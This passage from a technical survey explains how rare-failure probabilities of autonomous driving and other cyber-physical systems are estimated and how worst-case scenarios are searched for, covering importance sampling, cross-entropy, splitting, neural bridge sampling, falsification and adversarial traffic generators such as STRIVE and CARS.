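which is 0.00004 at x = 4.5 and falls from there. The average of the squared weights over all runs, counting zero for safe ones, is e^20.25 · P(X ≥ 9) ≈ 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, or 6.1 times p². Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 5.1 p² per run. A 10% error therefore needs 5.1/0.1² ≈ 510 runs, some 58,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for having enough runs. The condition depends on q*(x)/q(x), the factor by which the proposal undersamples a scenario x compared with the ideal proposal, where x is drawn from the failures according to how often they really occur. As failures become rarer, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability converges to 1 if and only if this factor becomes negligible compared with the number of runs,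 N. In plain sampling the factor is 1/p for every failure, so N has to be much larger than 1/p. For the proposal centred at 4.5, the factor is never above 12.

Weights can also be used to predict behaviour in one kind of traffic from results in another, as long as the two overlap. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, ran a simulated car separately on straight roads, bends, junctions and roundabouts. They then reweighted the runs to predict its behaviour on routes that joined these pieces. For one requirement, all seven predictions came within 5.4 percentage points of direct simulation. For another, one prediction was off by 11.6 points. They attribute this error to poor overlap between the states in which cars left one piece and those in which the simulated runs of the next piece began.

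### The cross-entropy method

In a real simulator nobody knows in advance where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method learns this from the runs themselves. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any mean, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal q*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over the real failures. Minimising it amounts to fitting the family to a sample of failures. At the start there are no failures to fit, so the method begins with an easier target and tightens it:

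1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, starting with P₀ or something near it, and run them.
2. Set a temporary threshold so that a small share of the batch, say the most dangerous 1%, falls at or below it. If this would be lower than the real threshold γ, use γ.
3. Weight the selected runs by p₀(x)/q(x) and fit the family to them. Move the proposal all or part of the way to the fit.
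4. Repeat until the proposal produces real failures often enough.
5. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

In the example above, with the spread fixed and the mean free to change, the most dangerous 1% of the first batch lies above 2.33 and averages 2.67. The second batch is centred on 2.67, and 1% of its runs lie above 4.99. That is past the real threshold of 4.5, so the method selects every run above 4.5, and their weighted average is 4.70. After two rounds, the method has a proposal that needs about 510 runs, the same as the one chosen by hand.

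If the spread is also fitted, the result is a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate then has infinite variance, because the curve falls off so much faster than P₀ that the weights grow without limit for failures farther out. The damage is small in this example because a sample of 500 runs typically reaches only to about 5.3, and the failures beyond that hold less than 2% of the failure probability. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) notes that many well-chosen proposals likewise produce extreme weights only in draws too rare to cause trouble in practice. It therefore bounds the error provided all N draws stay where the weights are moderate, and shows that they probably will. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, instead restrict the final proposal to mixtures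 of bell curves with finite variance. They warn that finite variance alone doesn't make an estimate stable with a fixed number of runs.

### Failures in two places

Suppose the system also fails if X ≤ −4.5, perhaps because it handles a car that speeds up sharply as badly as one that brakes. The true failure probability doubles to 6.8 in a million. With the proposal still centred at 4.5, the probability that a run lands in the new region is about 10⁻¹⁹. After 510 runs, a tester will get an estimate of about 3.4 in a million with a standard error of about 0.34. This estimate is ten standard errors too low, but the tester cannot tell that from the sample.

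The estimate is still right on average, but this is useless in practice because it relies on extremely rare runs that land in the new region, each with a weight above 15 trillion, to offset all the low estimates. Beh and colleagues' condition reveals the problem, because the undersampling factor is above 10¹⁸ for half of the real failures. Reaching a true relative error of 10% would take about 7 × 10²⁰ runs, compared with 15 million for plain sampling.

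*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version, in which the overlooked region can be nearer or farther than the known one. The true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error the tester computes from the sample stays modest. The estimate can be much less than half the true probability. If the overlooked region began at −3.5, the true probability would be about 70 times the estimate.

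A proposal that draws half its runs from a bell curve centered at 4.5 and half from one centered at −4.5 again needs only 510 runs. More generally, Arief and colleagues show that, for normally distributed inputs, a mixture works if it has one bell curve at each *dominating point*, roughly the most probable failure in its part of the space. The tester must first find those points, using the search methods described in later sections.

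The cross-entropy method can't be relied on to find all the failures when it fits a single bell curve and the failures lie on both sides of the safe scenarios. The curve can settle on one side, or it can stretch across both so that most runs test the safe scenarios in between. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, saw the first problem with a simulated pendulum that a controller keeps upright against random pushes. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and does so in about 20 of every million runs. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, a version of the cross-entropy method pushed in only one direction and its estimate of the failure probability was 54% too low. The spread between trials was only 5 percentage points, so their agreement was no evidence that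 the estimate was right.

The same method did better on a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance system, where its estimates were 18% too low on average. It sampled intruding aircraft approaching from below more often than those from above, although both were equally dangerous. Delecki and colleagues' own method trains a neural network to choose each disturbance from the current state of the system. The network can learn to push the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning, so one bell curve at each moment covers falls in both directions. The method's average error was at most 6% on the pendulum, the aircraft system, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and an F-16's system for avoiding the ground. The researchers could check these estimates with plain sampling because the failures were only moderately rare, but they could not have done so for failures with a probability of one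 in a billion.

### The highway experiment

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to their model of Interstate 80, in which each scenario has about 500 random quantities. They tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on lidar (laser range-finding) and one that steered from camera images. They kept the proposals close to P₀. The distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds could change shape only within limits, and the mean of each of the 404 network weights governing the other drivers could shift by at most 0.01. These limits kept the simulated drivers realistic and the importance weights computable.

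For the lidar-based system, O'Kelly and colleagues fitted the proposal distribution in 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, using the most dangerous 1% of each round. They then drew 100,000 runs from it. The table gives dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for four thresholds of minimum time to collision.

| Lidar-based system | 0.14 s | 0.15 s | 0.19 s | 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 81 ± 8 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
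| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Plain, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 14 | 100 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |

With the same number of final samples, the cross-entropy estimates are more precise than those from plain sampling at the three lower thresholds and about equally precise at 0.20 seconds. This comparison leaves out the half a million runs spent on learning the proposal. If plain sampling had used all 600,000 runs, it would have been more precise at all four thresholds. At 0.14 seconds, its standard error would have been about 4.5, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. Learning a proposal is worthwhile when failures are much rarer than this, or when the tester goes on to draw many more runs from it. It also gives engineers a larger set of dangerous scenarios to study. Many of those found here were sideswipes, partly because measuring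 time to collision from the centre of the car gives lower values for hits from the side.

Learning took fewer runs for the camera-based system, with 20 rounds of 1,000 runs each. Dangerous runs occurred up to 18 times as often as under plain sampling.

| Camera-based system | 0.22 s | 0.23 s | 0.24 s | 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 50,000 runs | 59 ± 18 | 130 ± 29 | 190 ± 31 | 452 ± 135 |
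| Plain, 50,000 runs | 113 ± 46 | 206 ± 62 | 432 ± 90 | 675 ± 113 |

O'Kelly and colleagues describe the cross-entropy estimates as better calibrated, but a smaller standard error shows only that an estimate is more precise. All four cross-entropy estimates are 33% to 56% lower than the plain ones, as they would be if the method had missed a group of failures.

Chance could also explain the gaps, which are 1.1, 1.1, 2.5 and 1.3 standard errors. They aren't independent. A run with a time to collision of 0.21 seconds counts at every threshold, so one unlucky sample can push all four estimates the same way.

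Still, the proposal seems to have undersampled some dangerous scenarios. It boxed in the tested car, made the cars behind it 20% faster, and halved the variance of the starting conditions, so collisions that begin in other ways got fewer runs. The standard errors also suggest undersampling. Between 0.24 and 0.25 seconds, the estimate rises by 262 per million while its standard error jumps from 31 to 135. If these errors come from the usual formula, at least one run in that band had a weight above 3, which means the proposal produced that scenario less than a third as often as P₀ does. For the lidar-based system, too, the cross-entropy estimate is below the 1.3-million-run baseline at three of the four thresholds, by 2.5 standard errors at 0.19 seconds.

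Because the proposals stayed close to P₀, a partial shortfall seems more likely than a complete miss like the one in the worked example. Many more plain runs would settle this, but simulations of the camera-based system ran about 15 times slower, and the 50,000 plain runs in the table are the only check on that system's estimate.

### Multilevel splitting and the OpenPilot test

Splitting avoids the need to choose a family of proposals. It breaks the rare event into a chain of events that aren't rare, using thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … that end at γ:

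p = P₀(f ≤ L₁) · P₀(f ≤ L₂ given f ≤ L₁) · … · P₀(f ≤ γ given f ≤ the level before)

If failure means X ≥ 4.5 and each level keeps a tenth of the remaining scenarios, the levels are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. Of the scenarios beyond 4.26, 34% are also beyond 4.5. The probability of failure is therefore 0.1⁵ × 0.34, or 3.4 in a million, and each factor is large enough to estimate from a few hundred samples.

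The tester starts with N draws from P₀, ranks them by danger, discards a fixed share of the safest and replaces them with copies of the survivors. To make the copies differ from their originals, the tester makes a series of small random changes to each one, rejecting any change that would take it back above the current level. The tester accepts or rejects the other changes by a standard rule, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes the scenarios follow P₀ within that level. Then the tester ranks the scenarios again and sets the next level.

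*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) points out that the variance of the splitting estimate, relative to p², grows only with log(1/p), compared with 1/p for plain sampling. Going from one failure in 100,000 to one in a billion multiplies this relative variance by 10,000 for plain sampling, but only by about 1.8 for splitting. The theory assumes that the random changes explore each level thoroughly. If dangerous scenarios form separate regions, small changes may never cross between them, and a region that looks safe until the last levels can lose all its samples early on.

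Arief and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. Splitting underestimated the failure probability by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve underestimated it by about 50%, even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A version with two bell curves did well. Real test programmes deal with far less extreme probabilities, but in the pendulum example the single bell curve failed at ordinary probabilities too.

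Norden and colleagues used splitting to evaluate OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways under a driver's supervision. They call this the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. They connected OpenPilot to the CARLA driving simulator and put it on a one-kilometre stretch of highway with five other cars, varying the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour. Each run lasted up to ten seconds, and they counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure.

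OpenPilot failed about once in 10,000 runs, which at 20 metres per second is once in 1,250 miles. To check this rate, Norden and colleagues made about 160,000 runs with plain sampling. At that rate, these would contain about 16 failures, so the check itself is uncertain by about a quarter. With equal numbers of runs, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with plain sampling for the rarest events, but plain sampling was better for events more common than one in a thousand.

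They then used the failures that splitting had found to train a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that can turn simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. Using it as a proposal reduced the variance about a hundredfold compared with plain sampling. In this comparison, unlike the highway one, plain sampling got extra runs to match those spent on finding the failures. The proposal could still miss failures that splitting had missed, since the network learned only from the ones splitting found.

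The failures fell into four clusters, defined by whether there was direct sunlight or rain and whether the difference in speed between the cars was small or large. Those in rain were typically twice as probable under P₀ as those in sunlight. In one of the sunlight crashes, the vision software lost track of the car ahead and correctly marked its position as very uncertain. The planning software didn't allow enough for this uncertainty, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car. Neither component had broken down, so testing them separately would probably have missed this failure.

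A rate of one failure in 1,250 miles is hard to reconcile with OpenPilot's road record. OpenPilot had driven more than ten million miles by then, which at that rate would mean 8,000 crashes or very near misses, yet Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. The simulation did not include a driver who could step in, the software's disengagement when the driver looks away, or the radar that most of the cars have. The simulated weather and traffic may also have been harsher than real conditions.

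### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting uses only the ranking of the runs. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, also use the slope of the safety measure, which shows how to change a scenario to make it more dangerous. They replace the hard levels with a gradual penalty. At stage k, a failing scenario keeps its density under P₀, while a safe one has density

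ρₖ(x) = p₀(x) · e^(−βₖ(f(x) − γ)).

At β₀ = 0 this is just P₀. As β grows, safe scenarios fade out and only failures remain. Each stage has four steps:

1. Raise β as far as possible while the new distribution still overlaps well with the old one.
2. Resample the scenarios in proportion to their new density divided by their old one, then move them with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. This treats each scenario as a ball rolling over a landscape and uses the slopes of p₀ and f to steer it towards probable and dangerous places.
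3. Train a normalizing flow that maps the new samples onto a standard bell curve. Doing this at every stage brings neighbouring distributions closer together.
4. Estimate the ratio of the total masses of the two distributions, Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁. This is the average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over the old samples divided by the average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over the new ones, with both densities adjusted for the mapping.

Once a large enough share of the samples are failures, the estimate of p is the product of all the ratios and that share. The fourth step gives the method its name, since √(ρₖ₋₁ρₖ) bridges the two distributions. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with many samples and thorough exploration, the computation needed to reach a given relative error grows with the square of log(1/p).

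They compared the methods on equal budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. The table gives each method's relative error, measured as the root mean square over ten trials.

| Test | Failures per million | Plain | Splitting | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional function | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
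| Racing program A | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

MountainCar is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally verified that one neural network always succeeds from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, and the network failed 16 times in a million. The failing scenarios form a thin, twisted region that is hard to explore with small random changes, so splitting did worse than plain sampling. Neural bridge sampling without the normalizing flows also did worse than plain sampling, with an error of 62%.

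The rockets had to land on a pad with a radius of 15 metres, and each scenario consisted of 100 numbers describing gusts of wind. The designers' target was a failure rate below 10 in a million. Only neural bridge sampling could show with confidence that Rocket 1 did not meet this target. The two racing programs drove from images and had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but program A had disastrous runs more than twice as often as program B. The difference between them in the extreme range could not be detected with plain sampling.

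The racing simulator couldn't supply slopes, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical approximation to f and used its slopes. Even the best method's estimates were then typically off by a third to a half. That error is small enough to rank two programs whose failure rates differ by a factor of 2.6, but too large to certify either one against a strict limit.

### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

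A standard error from an importance sample is trustworthy only if the proposal has covered the failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that holds even if it hasn't. They draw a share a of the runs from a learned proposal and the rest from P₀ itself. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − a), so an overlooked failure can't have a weight in the trillions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

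p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(1 − a)(N − 1)),

where p̂ is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted scores in the sample.

The last term accounts for failures that the sample may have missed, and it is large. For 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/N, almost three times the 3/n bound from plain sampling when no failures are observed. In the example with two failure regions, suppose half of 510 runs come from the proposal at 4.5 and half from P₀. The estimate will again be about 3.4 in a million, but the bound will be about 3.4%, ten thousand times higher. Reducing the last term to a tenth of the true failure probability would take 25 million runs, more than plain sampling needs for a 10% standard error.

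The bound is useful for failures that are less rare. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone that left its permitted altitude range in about 1.37% of runs. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. For adaptive cruise control with a failure rate of 0.85%, their bound also approached the true rate faster than the plain sampling bound did.

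Going lower requires knowing something about the system. Arief and colleagues assume that making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe. Every safe run then proves that all milder scenarios are safe, and the tester counts everything not yet proved safe as a failure. Importance sampling on this enlarged failure set gives an upper bound on p, apart from a sampling error that the tester can control. The enlarged set has a jagged edge with many dominating points, so they use a neural network to replace the set with a smoother one that still contains every failure. In a simulated test with one car following another, this cut the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42.

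The assumption is plausible for car-following, where harder braking by the car in front is usually worse for the car behind. It fails when a more extreme action can prevent a crash. For example, a driver who swerves slightly may hit the automated car, while one who swerves harder may miss it.

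## Searching for the worst case

An importance sampler can miss a whole group of failures if nobody knows they exist. In *falsification*, the tester looks for such failures by ignoring the base distribution and searching for any scenario in which the system violates its safety requirement, however rarely that scenario occurs on the road.

### Falsification and related tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define falsification as finding a series of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or other drivers' actions, that makes the system break its specification. The search can stop once it finds one such series. *Worst-case search* continues and looks for the scenario with the lowest safety measure, f, so the choice of f matters more. Minimum time to collision is zero for every crash, so minimising it doesn't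 distinguish a scraped bumper from a fatal impact. To find the worst crash, a tester needs a measure that also accounts for impact speed.

*Adversarial examples*, best known from image recognition, come from a narrower search than falsification. The tester takes one input x₀, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and looks for a change δ that makes the system misread it but is too small for people to notice. The right answer stays the same because the change is so small. In falsification, the whole scenario can change, and the right response may change with it.

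Formal verification aims to cover every scenario in a given set, but O'Kelly and colleagues consider it unworkable for a whole car. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between simulation, which can handle large systems but checks only some cases, and formal verification, which checks all cases but works for fewer systems.

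| Task | Aim | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Find an x with f(x) ≤ γ | At the first failure |
| Worst-case search | Find the x with the lowest f(x) | When the budget runs out, unless f has a known minimum |
| Adversarial example | Find a δ no larger than ε for which the system gets x₀ + δ wrong | At the first error |
| Formal verification | Prove that f(x) > γ for every x in X | With a proof or a counterexample |

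### Turning a requirement into a number

A search for the worst case has to compare safe runs by how close they came to failure. Engineers often measure this with *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its statements combine simple conditions using "not", "and" and "or", and terms such as "always" and "eventually". Each statement has a *robustness*, ρ, whose size is the margin by which a run satisfies the statement (positive ρ) or violates it (negative ρ).

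The robustness ρ of the condition "speed is at most 120" is 120 minus the speed. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over the whole period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. With dₕ and dᵥ for the two distances, the requirement is

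always not (dₕ < 500 and dᵥ < 100).

The two conditions have robustness 500 − dₕ and 100 − dᵥ. "And" takes the smaller of these, "not" reverses its sign, and "always" takes the lowest value over time:

ρ = min over t of max( dₕ(t) − 500, dᵥ(t) − 100 ).

Suppose the aircraft are at the same height, 4,000 feet apart, and closing at 800 feet per second. A collision-avoidance computer tells one pilot to climb, and the aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second. If the pilot obeys at once, the critical moment comes after 4.36 seconds, when the aircraft are 509 feet apart horizontally and 109 feet apart vertically. The robustness is 9 feet, so the requirement holds by a small margin. If the pilot obeys one second late, the distances at the critical moment are 485 and 85 feet, and the robustness is −15 feet.

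For a delay of τ seconds, up to 4.5, the robustness is about 9.1 − 24.2τ feet. Delays of 0 and 0.3 seconds both pass, but robustness falls from 9 to 2 feet between them, which directs the search toward longer delays. Any delay above 0.38 seconds is a failure, and falsification can stop once it finds one. Worst-case search continues to the minimum of −100 feet, where the pilot waits at least 4.5 seconds to climb or never climbs. That scenario reveals hardly anything about the computer, because the pilot ignored its advice.

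Robustness is a safety measure with its threshold at zero, so the estimation methods in the last section could also use it. It is an imperfect guide for the search because it depends only on the critical moment, so changing any other part of the flight doesn't change ρ. The formula also treats a vertical foot the same as a horizontal one, although the vertical limit is five times tighter. Dividing each difference by its limit corrects this, but it can change which scenario ranks as the worst. When a requirement combines quantities in different units, the quantity with the largest numbers can dominate the search.

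### How the search proceeds

Falsification now means minimising ρ. The tester usually can't calculate the gradient of ρ because the system is a black box, so most methods rely on trial runs.

*Simulated annealing* makes a random change to the current scenario and runs the result. If ρ falls, the search moves to the new scenario. If ρ rises by Δ, the search still moves there with probability e^(−βΔ), where β grows as the search goes on. With β at 0.1, the search accepts a change that raises ρ by 5 feet 61% of the time, and with β at 1 only 0.7% of the time. Accepting more of these changes early on helps the search escape from scenarios that are worse than their neighbours but not the worst overall. *Evolutionary algorithms* keep a population of scenarios, combine the most dangerous ones and randomly alter their offspring.

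*Bayesian optimisation* suits slow simulators. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far, and the model predicts ρ for untried scenarios, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The next run tests the scenario where ρ could plausibly be lowest. If the model predicts 9 ± 1 feet for one scenario and 20 ± 15 for another, a rule that subtracts two standard deviations gives 7 and −10, so the search tries the second. The usual models become slow when there are many runs or when each scenario consists of many numbers.

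These methods treat a run as one long list of numbers, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the length of the run. Tree methods instead build the run piece by piece. A *rapidly exploring random tree* picks a random target situation, finds the closest situation it has already reached, and looks for a disturbance that moves the simulation from there towards the target, adding the result as a new branch. Stanford AI Lab describes failures this method found in an adaptive cruise control, in which the car in front moved in complicated ways that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. One version grows the tree backwards from a crash, but it requires a simulator that can start from any situation. *Monte Carlo tree search* needs much less access to the simulator. It replays every run from the start and tries branches that have scored well more often. Researchers used it to find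 failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system by controlling only the simulator's random seeds.

*Reinforcement learning* trains an attacker that chooses each disturbance from the current situation. Training can take many runs, but the tester can reuse the attacker. Sitorus and colleagues trained one to steer several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system, and rewarded it for avoiding abrupt changes of course. They gave it a memory because it could observe only part of the simulation. The attacker could handle different encounters and could also be used against another version of the system.

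Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, let a language model choose the scenarios. In one benchmark, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, and the search sets the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three. The prompt includes the names of the inputs, the car's behaviour over time and the critical moment. Full throttle at only the first three points gives a top speed of 119.6 and a robustness of about 0.4, while full throttle throughout reaches 120.2 and fails the requirement. On 14 of 21 requirements, the language model needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools, and on six it typically found a failure in the first simulation.

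The names probably help a great deal, because anyone who reads "throttle" and "speed" will try full throttle early. Numerical methods can include a similar hint. *Las Vegas tree search*, for example, favours extreme values on the assumption that they are more likely to cause failures.

### Altering recorded traffic

Searches that generate traffic from scratch can produce drivers who behave unlike real ones, so many generators start with a recording and change it. One of these is *STRIVE*, which Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) presented in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* and which later researchers still use for comparison.

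STRIVE's traffic model is a neural network trained on nuScenes, a public set of recordings from city streets. The network describes each vehicle's movement over the next six seconds with 32 numbers and can turn any such set of numbers back into movement. The search adjusts the numbers for all the other vehicles until one of them hits the car under test. The driving software is a black box without slopes, so STRIVE trains its own approximation of what the car will do and uses the slopes of that. At each step it minimises a sum of four penalties:

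distance to the car + implausible movement + departure from the recording + other collisions.

Rempe and colleagues tested their own rule-based planner, which can't change lanes. They started with 1,200 recorded sequences and picked fewer than 500 that looked likely to yield a useful collision. A scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes, so 500 would take a little over two days if run one after another. The planner crashed in 1.2% of the scenes before they were altered and in 27.4% afterward. To remove hopeless cases, a second search looked for a path that would have avoided each crash, and it found one for 86.8% of the crashes.

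STRIVE enforces plausibility less strictly for the attacking vehicle than for the rest of the traffic. Its traffic model had learned from recordings without collisions, so a strong penalty on implausible movement made collisions hard to produce. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduce that penalty to almost nothing for the vehicle closest to hitting the car. This attacker only has to obey vehicle physics and stay fairly close to realistic movement, while the other vehicles have to drive like those in the recordings. STRIVE also ignores vehicles behind the car when choosing an attacker, to avoid malicious rear-end collisions.

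*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes CARS, one of the newest scenario generators. At every step, a classifier scores the vehicles around the car being tested by how threatening their positions are, and the role of attacker can pass from one vehicle to another. A *diffusion model*, which generates movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers, first learns to drive from recordings. Reinforcement learning then trains it to close in on the tested car and hit it.

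The system under test was another diffusion model that plans a car's path. CARS produced 408 collisions with it on nuScenes scenes. For each one, Xiao and colleagues replayed the attacker's movement and replaced the tested planner with a model of a competent driver from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. This driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. It avoided the crash in 362 cases (88.7%). Training rewards the attacker for approaching and hitting the car, and the reward has no term for blame, so the researchers checked for blame afterwards.

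Much of the search effort goes into training the attacker, which also worked against two other planners without retraining (87.8% and 86.0% of collisions were avoidable). Xiao and colleagues compare generators by the collisions they produce, so the comparison can't show which generator needs the fewest simulations. The comparison includes SafeSim, another diffusion-based generator, and Bezier-CAT, which sends the attacker along a smooth curve to intercept the car. The columns show the share of collisions that each of three reference drivers would have avoided, and the share of time the attacker's movement exceeded physical limits.

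| Generator | UN model | Japanese model | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

Rempe and colleagues found a way out of 86.8% of STRIVE's collisions, yet the UN model avoids only 7.3%. The two results come from different planners and different definitions of "avoidable". STRIVE's second search is given the attacker's future movements and can steer. The UN model keeps to the original path and can only brake after a delay, which is little use in a head-on collision, the type that STRIVE produced most often.

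### A crash can always be arranged

In one possible scenario, two cars approach each other on a two-lane road, each at 25 metres per second, and one swerves across the centre line. At a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, within the limits set by Xiao and colleagues, it moves two metres across in 1.15 seconds, so it can start to swerve when the cars are 58 metres apart. If the other driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, full braking in the remaining 0.4 seconds slows the car by less than 2.5 metres per second. A computer might react faster and dodge, but the search can then put a lorry alongside to block the way.

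A worst-case search over everything physically possible will therefore find a crash for any car that shares the road with others, so testers can't use the result to tell a good car from a bad one. This is the main objection to worst-case testing. Testers respond by limiting what the other drivers may do, or by deciding which crashes count against the car.

Physical limits cannot exclude the swerve in the example, because it is feasible and implausible only in that drivers hardly ever do it. Excluding it requires a judgement about likelihood. *SaFeR* (2026) makes this judgement explicitly by restricting the attacker to movements with a high probability under a model of human driving, but the tester still has to decide how high. The choice is awkward because, in STRIVE, a strict limit left hardly any collisions to find and a loose one let the attacker behave oddly. The choice also depends on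 the tails of the traffic model, which are poorly known.

Traffic law is a less objective limit on the search than it looks. Corso and colleagues describe a search that penalises other vehicles for breaking domain-specific rules, which can keep them within the law. *KG-ASG* (2026) also includes consistency with the rules among its aims. This removes the head-on swerve, but a strict version also removes everyone who runs a red light, and the car that was going about 95 mph before the fatal San Francisco crash. The car under test could then pass even if it would hit every red-light runner it met. Testers have to decide whether to put the common offences back in, which means judging likelihood, or to leave them out because the other driver is at fault, which means assigning blame.

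The remaining option is to let the other drivers do anything, but count only crashes that a competent driver would have avoided. This is closest to what regulators ask, and it still counts a crash with a red-light runner whom an alert driver would have seen coming. The count depends heavily on how competence is defined. Of CARS's collisions, 73.8% were avoidable for all three reference drivers and 97.8% for at least one. At roundabouts, where a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash, the UN model avoided 57.5%.

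A simpler rule can badly misjudge whether a crash was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if at any instant the car had five metres of room to the side, or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance, v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres. At 25 metres per second, that distance is just under 50 metres. Taken literally, the rule counts the head-on crash above as avoidable, because the car had 58 metres of clear road when the swerve began. The paper treats the rule as only weak evidence that a crash exposes a fault engineers can correct.

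Hindsight causes a similar problem. Someone who already knows that a car will cut in can avoid it by slowing down before it moves. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by including in the specification when the response may begin. The search first moves the attacker against a car that doesn't react. It then holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for a response that starts only after the attack is observable. Each search ran for up to four rounds of 300 steps per vehicle. The method produced 284 valid scenarios in 400 attempts (71%), compared with 57% for a conventional method tuned separately for each type of scenario.

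In all 284, a car that kept going until the attack was observable and then braked in its lane would have avoided the collision. None required braking at more than 2 metres per second squared, half of what the UN model treats as comfortable. Zeng and colleagues note that a constant in the specification sets how hard the car has to brake. Their method produces fair tests, but the tester decides how difficult they are by choosing this constant.

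The objection is a good reason not to judge a car by its worst case. It matters much less for finding faults through falsification, because a rough judgement of how likely a scenario is will often be enough. Engineers can see that a car should cope with an ordinary cut-in without knowing whether it happens once in a hundred miles or once in a thousand. STRIVE produced many head-on collisions, which drew attention to the planner's inability to change lanes. Rempe and colleagues also used the altered scenes to retune the planner. This cut its crash rate on difficult scenes it had not seen before from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised its rate on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. With a second set of parameters, used only when danger seemed near, the rate on ordinary scenes returned to 4.6% and the rate on difficult ones was 54.3%.

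A competent-driver test can also discard useful information. If no person could have prevented a crash, the test doesn't count it as a failure, even if a computer could have prevented it by reacting in a tenth of a second. The crash is still part of the residual risk because the passengers would still have been hurt.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures proves only that the system was safe in the scenarios tested. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because it assumes that the tester drew the scenarios from P₀, whereas a million safe runs in a search may all be variations of one cut-in.

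A search may find no failures because it is the wrong kind of search for the system. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports a comparison in which a tool called FReaK needed very few simulations to find failures, but found none on two benchmarks where another tool did. An engineer who had used only FReaK might have concluded that those two systems were safe.

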